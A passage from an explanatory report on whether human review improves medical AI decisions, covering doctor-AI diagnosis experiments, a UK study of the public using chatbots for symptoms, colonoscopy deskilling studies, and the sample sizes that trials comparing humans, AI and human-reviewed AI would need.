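| Doctors with GPT-5, after its suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

In 178 cases, GPT-5 was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong. Doctors switched to the right diagnosis in 85 of these cases but not in the other 93. They changed only one of their 69 right first answers to a wrong one, but GPT-5 probably agreed with many of those 69, so this doesn't show how well the doctors would resist bad advice. The main problem here was underreliance, whereas people in earlier experiments followed most of the wrong advice they were given.

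The AI group's first answers were also much worse than those of doctors without AI. The AI group may have tried less hard because it knew a suggestion was coming, or the groups may have differed from the start. Either way, the rise from 37.2 to 57.5 per cent is the fairer measure of the benefit.

Better design can narrow the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), researchers responded to Goh's result by building a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 85 and 82 per cent with two ways of working with it, compared with 75 per cent using ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. Access to GPT-4 also raised scores in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial in which 92 doctors made patient management decisions that had no clear right answers.

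Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in only 33 per cent of direct comparisons. The share was lower when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. Much of the evidence that human review makes AI answers less accurate comes from neat written cases, where models do best.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

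The patient with two medicines has no clinician to summarise the case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

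| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Most of the experiments with doctors found that AI helped at least somewhat, but in this study it didn't help, even though the models could produce the right answers.

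When people described the symptoms themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent when the models had the full scenario. People then named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time. So the rate fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the model answered and by at least 34 more afterwards.

Missing information explains part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's opening message left out details the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users limited what the model could suggest by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

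The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One was rightly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss may reflect people's difficulty in choosing among the models' suggestions more than a tendency to ignore them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions in each conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these were relevant. People named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, so although they had the final say, they chose hardly better than someone picking from the model's list at random.

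The gap between 95 and 34.5 per cent may exaggerate how much involving people lowers accuracy. An answer counted as right if any of the conditions in it was relevant, so longer lists may have raised the models' scores. The models alone were also given complete, professionally written scenarios, whereas a patient at home has to supply the facts, whoever makes the decision.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and say it is unclear whether newer models would do better with real users. A company can't find out by testing a model on patients simulated by another model. When the researchers tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did.

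### Whether the ability to oversee lasts

Even a reviewer who can catch errors today may lose the skill by relying on the AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 Polish doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 their four clinics began using an AI on some days to mark possible growths on the screen.

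The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers still found a fall after allowing for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

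This study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that doctors could have found less simply because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months.

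Another figure in the study supports his caution. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, no better than before the AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a change in patients would explain a fall on days both with and without AI. Loss of skill could also explain it, but only if the AI failed to make up for the loss.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as a source of hypotheses to test.

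A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
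| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group was measurably better or worse after using it than before. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would not help a hospital that uses it permanently.

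In a letter published under the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave one task to a reliable tool may give more attention to others. They consider this unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend that doctors practice regularly with the AI switched off and that hospitals separately track doctors' performance with and without AI.

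Neither study measured how well people notice the AI's mistakes while using it, which is the skill a person with the final say needs most. A doctor might search well with the AI off and still miss a growth that it fails to mark, just as Skitka's students missed events that their aid didn't flag. The results for bowel examinations also may not apply to a patient who has stopped reading leaflets because a chatbot is quicker.

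### Trials that could settle it

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run trials in ordinary use, randomly assigning each case to a person alone, an AI alone, or a person who sees the AI's answer and has the final say. They should count serious errors separately, because overall accuracy gives every mistake the same weight.

Serious errors are rare, so such trials have to be large. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in one case in 1,000 and human review halves that rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, each group needs about

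$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.001 + 0.0005)}{(0.001 - 0.0005)^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

cases. The experiments with 50 or 100 doctors could not have come close.

Trials of this size are possible. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to readings with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which a reading may have missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference was enough to conclude that AI support was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it was better.

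MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone. In another trial that Sánchez describes, an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it, but the trial didn't test whether a specialist with the final say would have done better.

Letting an AI decide alone may be unethical, or illegal where the law requires human oversight. Researchers can still partly test whether people decide better than the AI by recording its decision on every case without acting on it, then comparing it with the person's decision and what later turned out to be true. This works for a scan that either shows a cancer or doesn't. It works less well for treatment, because nobody sees what would have happened to the patient under the other decision.

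A study of chatbots would need participants with real symptoms, because Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor simulated patients predict what users do. It could also include a group who review only the answers that are doubtful or could cause serious harm. If most of the benefit of review comes from those few cases, people could keep the final say there to prevent injuries, without rejecting many correct answers in other cases.
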